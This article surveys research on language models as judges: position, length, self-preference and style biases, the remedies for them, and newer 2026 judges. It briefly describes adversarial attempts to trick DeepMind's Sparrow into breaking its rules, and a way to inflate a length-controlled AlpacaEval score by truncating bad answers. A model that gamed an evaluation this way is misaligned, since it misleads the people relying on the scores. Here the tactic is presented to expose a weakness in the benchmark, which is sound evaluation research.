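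The filter also can't fix errors in how facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about Dick Hanley that mixed facts about a football figure and a swimmer of the same name. The paragraph scored 100% even though it described no real person, because Wikipedia supported each fact for one man or the other. I think this is the most important objection to checking texts piece by piece, because better splitting or a better checker wouldn't help as long as each fact is checked alone.

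### Rules of conduct

DeepMind applied the idea to the behavior of Sparrow, a research chatbot it presented in September 2022. Because "safe" is a vague standard, the team wrote 23 rules for Sparrow's replies, including bans on threats, insults and pretending to be human. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) describes how participants tried to trick Sparrow into breaking the rules. Raters then judged whether a reply had broken one specific rule, without weighing everything else about it.

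The team used these judgments to train a classifier that took a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimated whether Sparrow had broken that rule. Because the rule was part of the input, a single classifier could cover the whole list. The team also trained Sparrow with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following the rules and for giving answers that people preferred.

Even after training, Sparrow broke a rule in 8% of participants' attempts to make it do so, while the original dialogue model broke the rules about three times as often. Because participants were trying to cause violations, these rates are a poor guide to how often one would happen in ordinary use. They also depend on the list of rules, which DeepMind called preliminary and wanted to extend with help from experts and affected groups.

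Sparrow's rules supplemented overall judgment. A chatbot that refuses every request breaks few rules, so to make Sparrow useful, the team also needed people to choose the answer they liked best. For factual questions, participants judged whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence Sparrow cited supported it. Sparrow's answers met both criteria 78% of the time, though a plausible answer with a supporting source can still be wrong.

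### Where the units come from

All three approaches replace one broad judgment with narrow ones that people can make more consistently, but they catch different faults. Suppose a developer applies each to the landlord's notice, which gave the day as Thursday instead of Tuesday and mentioned repairs that never happened.

Units from a correct reference notice would cover the day, the hours and the advice to fill a jug, so they would reveal the wrong day but not the invented repairs. Units from the chatbot's notice, checked against the landlord's request, would reveal both errors. However, if the chatbot had left out the advice, the score wouldn't fall, because there would be no statement to check. A fixed list like Sparrow's lets the developer compare violation rates across thousands of different notices, but this polite notice would pass every rule against threats and insults despite its errors.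 Later checklists often take their questions from the user's instruction, so here they would cover the right day and a way to prepare.

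## What was wrong with single-score judges in 2023?

Tests in 2023 found that a judge's overall verdict could depend partly on the order of the answers, their length, their style or which model wrote them. But in mid-2023 there was also good evidence that developers could skip the extra work of splitting a text into facts or rules, because GPT-4's overall verdicts seemed to match people's about as well as people's matched each other. Nearly all the judges in the bias tests date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini still favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that one recent model, Claude Sonnet 4, preferred shorter answers.

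### The case for GPT-4

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the user asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes.

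GPT-4 compared each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. The researchers recorded a preference only if it chose the same answer both times, and otherwise they recorded a tie. They defined agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, such as GPT-4 and one of the people, gave the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first turn of each conversation:

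| | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| A person and the majority of people | 90% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The familiar claim of over 80% agreement comes from the top two rows, but the third row sets a higher standard. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees (33%), but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people (67%). A judge can therefore exceed the agreement rate between people just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a person's agreement with the majority as the upper limit for GPT-4. GPT-4 came within 5 points of that limit without ties, but fell 15 points short with ties.

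Excluding ties also removes more than a third of the votes, leaving 859 of 1,343. The removed votes include every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, so position bias can't lower the 85%.

Other evidence supports GPT-4 as a judge. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people question two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, it agreed with users on 87% of votes, excluding ties. In the MT-Bench study, raters who disagreed with GPT-4 then saw its explanation. They called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, although a persuasive explanation can still be wrong.

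Agreement rose from about 70% for models of similar strength to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The lower agreement on similar models is awkward for developers, who often want to know whether a new version of a chatbot is slightly better than the last.

### The order of the answers

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answer each opening question twice, then showed the two answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65.0% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46.2%, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 for only 23.8%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favored whichever answer came first, and Claude-v1 favored the first answer both times for 75.0% of all pairs.

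Part of Claude-v1's bias came from the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". When the assistants were renamed, the model favored the first answer in only 11.2% of pairs and the second in 28.7%.

A judge's explanation could look sensible on its own even when the verdict depended on the order of the answers. In one case, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 chose it for covering a wider range of topics, such as dress code. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 chose that one for the same reason, citing topics such as addressing people by their titles.

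This was a hard test because the pairs of answers were so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell which was better. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the swap. The subject mattered too, with verdicts staying the same for 86% of math and coding questions but only 42% of writing questions and 36% of humanities questions.

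Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that the order of the answers could decide which model won overall. They compared Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT on 80 questions and had judges score both answers from 1 to 10. The prompt told the judges not to let the order affect them. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answers came first and 82.5% when the same answers came second.

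GPT-4 was a more consistent judge than ChatGPT, but Vicuna's win rate still fell from 51.3% when its answer came first to 23.8% when it came second, and swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions. Against Alpaca-13B, a weaker chatbot, Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in either position, and GPT-4 changed its verdict on only 4 questions. ChatGPT changed its verdict on 42 questions even in this comparison.

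ChatGPT leaned toward the second answer in this study, whereas GPT-3.5 leaned toward the first in Zheng and colleagues' test. The prompts may explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues asked for the scores before the explanation, while Zheng and colleagues asked for the explanation first. Wording did affect the size of the bias. Asking GPT-4 for two scores instead of a preference lowered its consistency from 65.0% to 51.2%. Developers can't assume, then, that a model will always lean the same way.

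Three of the researchers also judged the Vicuna and ChatGPT answers. On average, each matched the group's majority verdict 71.7% of the time. GPT-4 matched it 52.7% of the time and ChatGPT 44.4%, with the answers in random order. The human figure is slightly inflated because each person's verdict helped determine the majority, but both models were well below it.

Like CheckList's invariance tests, these swaps don't require a known correct answer, so position bias is the easiest of the faults to establish.

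### Longer answers

Bias toward longer answers is harder to test because longer answers are often better. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by padding answers with repetition. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original, so five items became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%, or two of the 23.

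In one case, the original answer listed two processes in molecular biology, transcription and translation, and the padded answer described each of them twice. GPT-3.5 judged the padded answer more comprehensive, while GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the shorter answer.

GPT-4 could do well on this test and still favor long answers, because a list that repeats itself is fairly easy to spot. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, tested it on ordinary answers instead. They generated 100 answers to each of three writing prompts with a small version of Vicuna and had GPT-4 compare pairs in both orders. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always preferred it. The researchers note that the longer answers may simply have been better.

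They therefore turned to a dataset of conversations for which people had already chosen the more helpful of two versions. GPT-4 agreed with people often when they had chosen the longer version and much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. Saito and colleagues summarized the difference in one number:

verbosity bias = error rate when people chose the shorter version − error rate when people chose the longer version

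GPT-4 disagreed with the human verdict about 33 percentage points more often when people had preferred the shorter version than when they had preferred the longer one, a bias of 0.328. GPT-3.5's bias was 0.428.

Some of that gap could be ordinary disagreement between people. Suppose every rater picks the longer version 60% of the time, independently of the others. A second rater will then disagree with 60% of the first rater's choices of a shorter version but only 40% of the choices of a longer one. That gives a verbosity bias of 0.2 even though both raters have the same taste. People in this dataset did tend to favor longer versions, but Saito and colleagues couldn't calculate the bias between human raters because they had only one human verdict per pair. GPT-4 probably overvalues length, but by less than the measured 0.328.

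### A judge's own kind of writing

The evidence for self-preference was weaker. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was about 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and the judges also favored some other models. The researchers couldn't tell whether self-preference existed. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

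A more widely discussed result comes from *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-4 score news summaries by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5. People had already compared these summaries in pairs, and the paper grouped the pairs by whether people had preferred the human summary, preferred the model's or rated the two equal. On average, GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores in all three groups, including the one in which people had preferred the human summaries. The differences were small, with every average between 3.75 and 4 out of 5.

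Length can't easily explain this. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) collected the summaries for *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* and deliberately made them about equally long. The human ones averaged 53.2 words and the model's 52.0.

The human verdicts are a bigger problem. Six people judged the same 100 pairs, and their Krippendorff's alpha for overall preference was 0.07, barely above chance. They agreed more about which summary contained more facts, with an alpha of 0.32. Six other people might well have sorted the pairs into quite different groups, so GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong when it disagreed with these six.

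GPT-4 favored GPT-3.5's summaries in every group, even though the raters as a whole were evenly split, possibly because GPT-3.5 stayed much closer to the article. The passages it copied averaged 12.1 words, compared with about 2 for the freelancers. A judge that favors summaries close to the source would choose GPT-3.5's regardless of who wrote them. At least one freelancer had a similar preference, choosing the model's summary 57% of the time despite paraphrasing heavily in their own work.

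Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply the same criteria for quality when it writes and when it judges. They call their study preliminary but warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to satisfy its own criteria instead of the real ones. The judge and the writer were different models, so the experiment tests whether GPT-4 favors text from a related model rather than its own text.

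### Style over correctness

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions. Some versions contained factual errors, some imitated a learner's English, and half were only about 50 words long. Wu and Aji then edited the answers to make sure they had the intended faults. For a question about coping with stress, the version with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga.

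Judges compared the versions in pairs, and Wu and Aji turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess. An answer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. These are five of the twelve versions:

| Version | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1482 | 1320 | 1162 | 1091 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1206 | 1182 | 1024 | 1032 |
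| Correct, about 50 words | 1096 | 1052 | 1029 | 970 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 861 | 979 | 892 | 1025 |
| No factual errors but poor grammar, about 100 words | 771 | 904 | 1108 | 1015 |

GPT-4 rated the full correct answer far above the others, so factual accuracy did affect its judgments. But it preferred a longer answer with several minor errors to a short correct one, and an answer with major errors to a correct one in poor English. The experts strongly disagreed with it about grammar. They were undecided between the short correct answer and the longer one with minor errors. The crowdworkers rated even the answer with major errors above the short correct one, so a preference for length isn't limited to models.

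GPT-4's verdicts were partly defensible, because it was prompted to consider the level of detail. But its explanations sometimes identified factual errors in the answers it preferred. When Wu and Aji asked it about accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers at 1158 and the longer ones with minor errors at 993. GPT-4 had apparently detected the errors but given them too little weight in its overall verdicts.

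The study also casts doubt on agreement between judges as a sign of quality. With ties included, GPT-4's kappa was 0.11 with crowdworkers and 0.09 with experts, while the two groups' kappa with each other was 0.08. GPT-4 agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other, but both levels of agreement were hardly better than chance. GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a kappa of 0.51, perhaps because they shared preferences that people lacked. A second judge model may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes.

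Many comparisons have no right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AlpacaFarm's data. The instruction was to write a yes-or-no question, and the two responses were "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The dataset records the first as better, but both do exactly what the user asked.

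Zeng and colleagues discarded such cases and built LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses in which one clearly follows the instruction better. They adapted 100 pairs from existing datasets and designed the other 319 to mislead a judge. One method was to use a strong model's answer to a similar instruction as the worse response. For example, the user asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. One response is just "96", which is correct. The other explains how to calculate the surface area of any cube but never gives the number.

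On a sample of these misleading pairs, two experts agreed 95% of the time. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly 73.1% of the time and ChatGPT 32.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. ChatGPT's score is unfairly low because the researchers had discarded pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. GPT-4's result is more informative, though it doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would be misled in ordinary use. On the 100 pairs from existing datasets, GPT-4 was right 93.5% of the time.

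### Wrong sums

The judges also did badly on mathematics, where there are clear right answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to 10 math questions in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 judgments it accepted a wrong answer as correct.

In one case, GPT-4 judged two models' answers to a question about the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but one model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second answer correct. It answered $280 when given the question by itself, so seeing the wrong answer had apparently caused its mistake.

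Ten questions are too few for a precise error rate, but the example rules out the explanation that GPT-4 couldn't do the math. Math was also one of the subjects in which verdicts were most likely to stay the same when the answers were reordered, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have trusted the judge in a subject where it was often wrong.

### Sixteen judges

Most of these studies tested only two or three judges. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced CoBBLEr, a test for six biases, and applied it to 16 models. The models answered 50 questions and then judged each other's answers in pairs. Some prompts included a false claim that 85% of people preferred one answer, or an irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes oranges and apples. The study also measured several of the biases in people.

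| How often the judge chose... | Random choice | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Vicuna | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whichever answer was in its favored position, in both orders | 24% | 17% | 38% | 32% | 20% |
| its own answer | 24% | 78% | 58% | 27% | n/a |
| the longer answer | 50% | 56% | 63% | 53% | 52% |
| the answer with the false majority | 25% | 0% | 86% | 81% | 47% |
| the answer with the irrelevant remark | 25% | 0% | 6% | 78% | 35% |

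The false claim that most people preferred one answer had the most striking effect. ChatGPT followed it 86% of the time, far more often than people did. GPT-4 never followed it. A judge that ignored the claim would sometimes have picked the same answer by coincidence, so GPT-4 may have reacted against it.

GPT-4 was probably the strongest of the 16 models and deserved to win many of its comparisons, so its 78% for its own answers doesn't necessarily show extreme self-preference. Random choice is a fair standard only if all the answers are equally good. Koo and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that every model's answers were about equally similar to the reference answers, as measured automatically by BERTScore. That is weak evidence that the answers were equally good, since an answer can closely resemble a reference and still be wrong.

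Including the models' real names in the prompt also changed the result. GPT-4 then chose its own answers only 6% of the time, but its position bias became much stronger, so it is hard to tell how the names affected its self-preference.

The researchers also compared the judges' rankings of the models with people's, using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives the top places the most weight. The average overlap was 0.44 between a judge and a person and 0.54 between two people. Koo and colleagues concluded that models were still unsuitable as fair judges, but agreement between people was also fairly low.

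### Which results are firm?

The evidence is strongest where researchers knew the right verdict or knew that it shouldn't change, as with swapped answers, repeated lists, misleading pairs and sums. Where they compared judges with people's preferences, some of the apparent bias may be a reasonable judgment about quality. The table gives the main results.

| Fault | Test | Size of effect | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
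| Position | Two similar answers, order swapped (Zheng and colleagues) | Same verdict in 65.0%, 46.2% and 23.8% of pairs | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 |
| Position | Vicuna against ChatGPT, order swapped (Wang and colleagues) | Verdict changed on 37 and 66 of 80 questions | GPT-4, ChatGPT |
| Length | List repeated in new words (Zheng and colleagues) | Padded answer won in 8.7%, 91.3% and 91.3% of cases | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 |
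| Length | Errors when people chose the shorter or longer version (Saito and colleagues) | Error rate higher by 0.328 and 0.428 for shorter choices | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 |
| Self-preference | Own win rate compared with people's verdicts (Zheng and colleagues) | About 10% and 25% higher, none for GPT-3.5; inconclusive | GPT-4, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 |
| Self-preference | Human and GPT-3.5 summaries (Liu and colleagues) | Model's summaries scored higher in all three groups, by less than 0.25 points | GPT-4 |
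| Style over correctness | Longer answer with minor errors against short correct one (Wu and Aji) | Flawed answer rated 110 Elo points higher | GPT-4 |
| Style over correctness | Misleading pairs in LLMBar (Zeng and colleagues) | 73.1% and 32.0% correct; experts agreed on 95% | GPT-4, ChatGPT |
| Wrong grading of math | Ten questions in both orders (Zheng and colleagues) | Wrong answer accepted in 14 of 20 judgments | GPT-4 |
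| Following a false majority | Made-up statistic in the prompt (Koo and colleagues) | Followed 0% and 86% of the time | GPT-4, ChatGPT |

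## Which of these faults can be repaired while keeping one score?

A developer who distrusts a judge's overall verdict can correct it instead of splitting it into parts. The developer can ask the judge more than once, give it more information, adjust the results afterwards or add other judges. By April 2024, researchers had tried all of these methods. Most helped, and some cost so little that they were worth trying before writing rubrics or checklists.

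### Judging in both orders

The simplest remedy for position bias is the rule that Zheng and colleagues used in their agreement study, which counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer in both orders, and a tie otherwise. Suppose a developer compares a new version of a chatbot with the old one on ten prompts and gets these invented verdicts:

| Prompts | Verdict with new version first | Verdict with old version first | Result |
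|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | New | New | New version wins |
| 3 | Old | Old | Old version wins |
| 3 | New | Old | Tie |

On the last three prompts, the judge chose whichever answer came first. A developer who always showed the new version first would report seven wins out of ten, and one who always showed it second would report four. Judging each pair in both orders gives four wins, three losses and three ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the new version's win rate is 55%, the average of the 70% and 40% from the single orders.

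Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. When the result is a tie, the two answers may be equally good or the judge may be unreliable on that prompt. Showing each pair once, in random order, avoids the extra calls. Position bias then roughly cancels over thousands of prompts, although any single verdict may still depend on the order. Neither option corrects other biases, since a judge that favors long answers will favor them in both positions.

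Zheng and colleagues also tried adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict in both orders for 77.5% of pairs, up from 65.0%, but its agreement with people hardly changed, and the longer prompts cost four times as much. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent, but when it was still biased, it now favored the second answer instead of the first.

### Averaging several explanations

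A language model writes its output from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't influence them. Wang and colleagues therefore moved the explanation to the front, then had the judge write several explanations, each followed by new scores. They did this with the answers in both orders and averaged everything:

corrected score = sum of all the answer's scores / 2k

Here k is the number of explanations for each order. With three explanations per order, each answer gets six scores, and the answer with the higher average wins. Unlike the rule that counts only consistent wins, averaging keeps some information about how strongly the judge preferred an answer.

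They tested the method on the 80 comparisons of Vicuna and ChatGPT that three of them had judged by hand. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Procedure | Match with the human majority | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | $2.00 |
| Explanation first | 56.5% | $2.00 |
| Three explanations, random order | 58.7% | $3.19 |
| Six explanations, random order | 60.9% | $6.38 |
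| Three explanations in each order | 62.5% | $6.38 |

Asking for the explanation first cost nothing extra and produced more than a third of the total gain. The last two procedures cost the same, so the difference between them is the gain from balancing the order, which was only 1.6 points, or about one question out of 80. Even the best result was well below the three people's average of 71.7%.

Wang and colleagues then used disagreement among the six verdicts to decide which questions to give to people. Giving them the 20% with the most divided verdicts raised agreement with the correct answers to 73.8% and cost $23.10, compared with $30 for one person to judge all 80 questions. But the human verdicts on those 16 questions seem to come from the same majority vote that defined the correct answers, which would make them right automatically. GPT-4 would then have been right on about 67% of the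 other 64 questions but only about 7 of the 16 given to people, so divided verdicts do seem to help identify its mistakes.

### Giving the judge a correct answer

GPT-4's errors in grading math needed a different remedy, because it often made the same mistake whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues first told it to solve each problem itself before grading, which cut the judgments that accepted a wrong answer from 14 out of 20 to 6. The remaining errors often came from copying a chatbot's work. One question asked how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. GPT-4 correctly answered 19 when it saw the question alone. When grading, it repeated one chatbot's working almost word for word and arrived at the same wrong answer, 20.

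The better remedy was to have GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the chatbots' answers, and then include its solution in the grading prompt as a reference answer. This reduced the errors to 3 out of 20. It requires only one extra call per question, because the developer can reuse the solution for every chatbot. But it only works if the judge can solve the problem or someone else supplies the solution.

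Even a correct reference answer doesn't guarantee good grading. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) gave judges factual questions with reference answers written by people and asked whether a chatbot's answer was correct. On one dataset, GPT-4's kappa with human graders was 0.627, slightly worse than the 0.651 from a program that simply searched for the reference text in the answer. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was using its own background knowledge instead of comparing the two texts. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa rose to 0.725, but the same instruction made GPT-3.5 much worse.

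### Correcting for length afterwards

AlpacaEval, a popular automatic benchmark, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge, a version of GPT-4, estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Developers could raise their win rates just by making their models wordier. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by estimating what each win rate would have been if the model's answers had been as long as the baseline's.

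They fitted a logistic regression, which turns a sum of influences into a probability between 0 and 1, to the judge's existing verdicts:

probability of winning = logistic(model + length + instruction)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The three terms are:

- **Model:** how much better or worse the model is than the baseline overall.
- **Length:** φ × tanh(d/s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off, so an answer gains little from becoming even longer once it is already much longer than its rival.
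- **Instruction:** how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, multiplied by how much that difficulty affects the comparison with this model.

The corrected win rate is the predicted probability of winning, averaged over all the instructions, with the length term set to zero. Suppose a wordy chatbot has a model term of −0.4, a length term of 0.8 and an instruction term of 0. Its predicted probability of winning is logistic(0.4), or 60%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the chatbot was favored to win only because its answers were longer.

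To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The original win rate of one GPT-4 version ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one. The corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. On the leaderboard, the correction raised an older GPT-4 version by 20 places. Its answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's. Several models with long answers fell 8 places.

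The corrected ranking also agreed better with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, with the Spearman correlation across 38 models rising from 0.94 to 0.98. The researchers call this increase significant, but its p-value was 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The original ranking was already close to Arena's, so the main benefit is probably that developers gain less from wordy answers.

The correction needs no extra calls to the judge, but it introduces a new way to cheat. A developer can cut a model's bad answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributes the losses to their length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the original win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still far too high. The method also corrects only a model's average over many instructions,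 so a developer can't use it to decide whether a particular long answer deserved to win.

### Using several judges

A panel of judge models from different companies should dilute each model's preference for its own writing. Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere combined three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged the answers separately. The panel then decided by majority vote whether a factual answer was correct, or averaged the scores when comparing chatbots.

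The panel's ranking of chatbots had a Pearson correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 alone. Its three smaller models together also cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4. But Haiku and GPT-3.5 each reached 0.883 alone, so about two thirds of the improvement came from replacing GPT-4 and a third from combining judges.

The evidence on bias was more encouraging. On one set of factual questions, judges tended to overrate their own models most. The panel's errors varied less from one chatbot to another, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the judge whose errors varied most.

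Later studies found that larger panels add surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between judges' errors)

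Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with similarly correlated errors could not raise that number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

The best single judge roughly matched the panel on one dataset and beat it on three others, including one where the task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. However, a developer can't identify the best judge without human labels, so a small panel is still a sensible choice for someone without them.

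Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges provided only about two effective votes by a similar measure. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two strong but redundant judges with judges that made different errors raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

### What a corrected score leaves out

Suppose the developer applies these remedies and the score for the landlord's notice falls from 7 to 6.2. The new score may be more accurate, but the developer still can't tell from it that the notice gives the wrong day.

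The developer also has no separate criterion to change. Adding "the correct day matters most" to the prompt might help, but without a separate score for the day, it is hard to check whether the judge followed the instruction. Length control lets the developer remove one influence, but only because a program can count words. A reference notice would make the error easier for the judge to detect, but the judge would still produce a single score.

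### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Position bias is weaker in some newer judges, but measurements vary widely. *Judging the Judges*, which tested five models in 2025, measured it at no more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 and called it negligible. However, the test gave each judge two identical answers, and the 2023 judges had already passed that test by calling a tie, so the result can't show that judges have improved.

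Norman and colleagues used real pairs of answers from MT-Bench and measured the share of each judge's verdicts that went to the answer shown first. The gap between that share and one half ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had a gap of 0.083, so it chose one of the two positions about 58% of the time.

A good result on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 0.041 in that study, but *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order changed the model's verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them, and whichever came first both times in only one.

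Close comparisons remain the hardest. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) asked judges which of two texts students would find easier, and found position bias mostly in pairs that people had ranked close together. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight judges compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts were inconsistent after the answers were swapped, and even the best judge's rate was 24.4%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the older GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts.

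The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdicts for any of their 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* compared short answers with versions padded to nearly three times the length. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version 40 percentage points more often than the shorter one, Llama 3.3 70B chose it 44 points more often, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. As in 2023, padding is the more direct test.

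The strongest bias in that study was toward formatting. Four of the five judges chose text with headings and bullet points over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time. Two human readers did so 57% of the time, but two readers are too few for a precise comparison. A developer could avoid the problem by removing the formatting before judging.

*Judging the Judges* also tested whether the 2023 rule of counting only consistent wins still helped. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label:

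| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 80.0 | 78.5 |

Ties probably explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the judges did so only 3% or 4% of the time when they saw each pair in a single order, so extra ties brought them closer to people. LLMBar has no ties, so every contradiction counts as an error, even though one of the two conflicting verdicts must have been right. The rule is suitable when a false win is worse than no verdict, but not when one answer is bound to be better.

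Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict was safer. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar, and no judge did worse with it on either benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the highest MT-Bench score, 71.0%, when the prompt combined reasoning with scores for five criteria and the judge saw the answers in both orders. None of the remedies reduced length bias in every model.

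Self-preference also persists in stronger models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, using pairs of answers that two other judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each model chose its own answer, minus a baseline from comparisons that didn't involve its answers. Several models could reliably tell good answers from bad ones but still favored their own. The study used judge models to decide which answers were equal in quality, and those judges may also be biased, though human experts agreed with 79.8% of the classifications in a deliberately difficult sample. Having the models compare answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but this gives up the single overall judgment.

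## Do written steps and separate criteria make a judge more accurate?

In March 2023, before researchers had documented most of these biases, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft released G-Eval, the method GPT-4 was using when it favored GPT-3.5's summaries. In G-Eval, the judge scores one criterion at a time, such as coherence, by following written steps. Later experiments suggest that the steps make little difference to accuracy. Judging criteria separately helped a weak judge a lot and GPT-4 only slightly, and one criterion often affected judges' scores for another.

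### How G-Eval scores a summary

Suppose a developer wants to know how coherent a news summary is. G-Eval's prompt has four parts:

1. The task description says that the judge will rate a summary of a news article on one criterion.
2. The definition explains coherence and sets a scale from 1 to 5. A coherent summary builds from sentence to sentence and isn't just "a heap of related information".
3. The evaluation steps explain how to proceed. The model writes these itself, after the developer gives it the first two parts followed by the words "Evaluation Steps:".
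4. The form comes after the article and the summary. It has one blank, for coherence, where the judge enters a number and nothing else.

In G-Eval, the model's steps for judging coherence were to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score. The developer can reuse these steps for every summary. However, checking whether the summary covers the key points partly measures relevance, which G-Eval scores separately.

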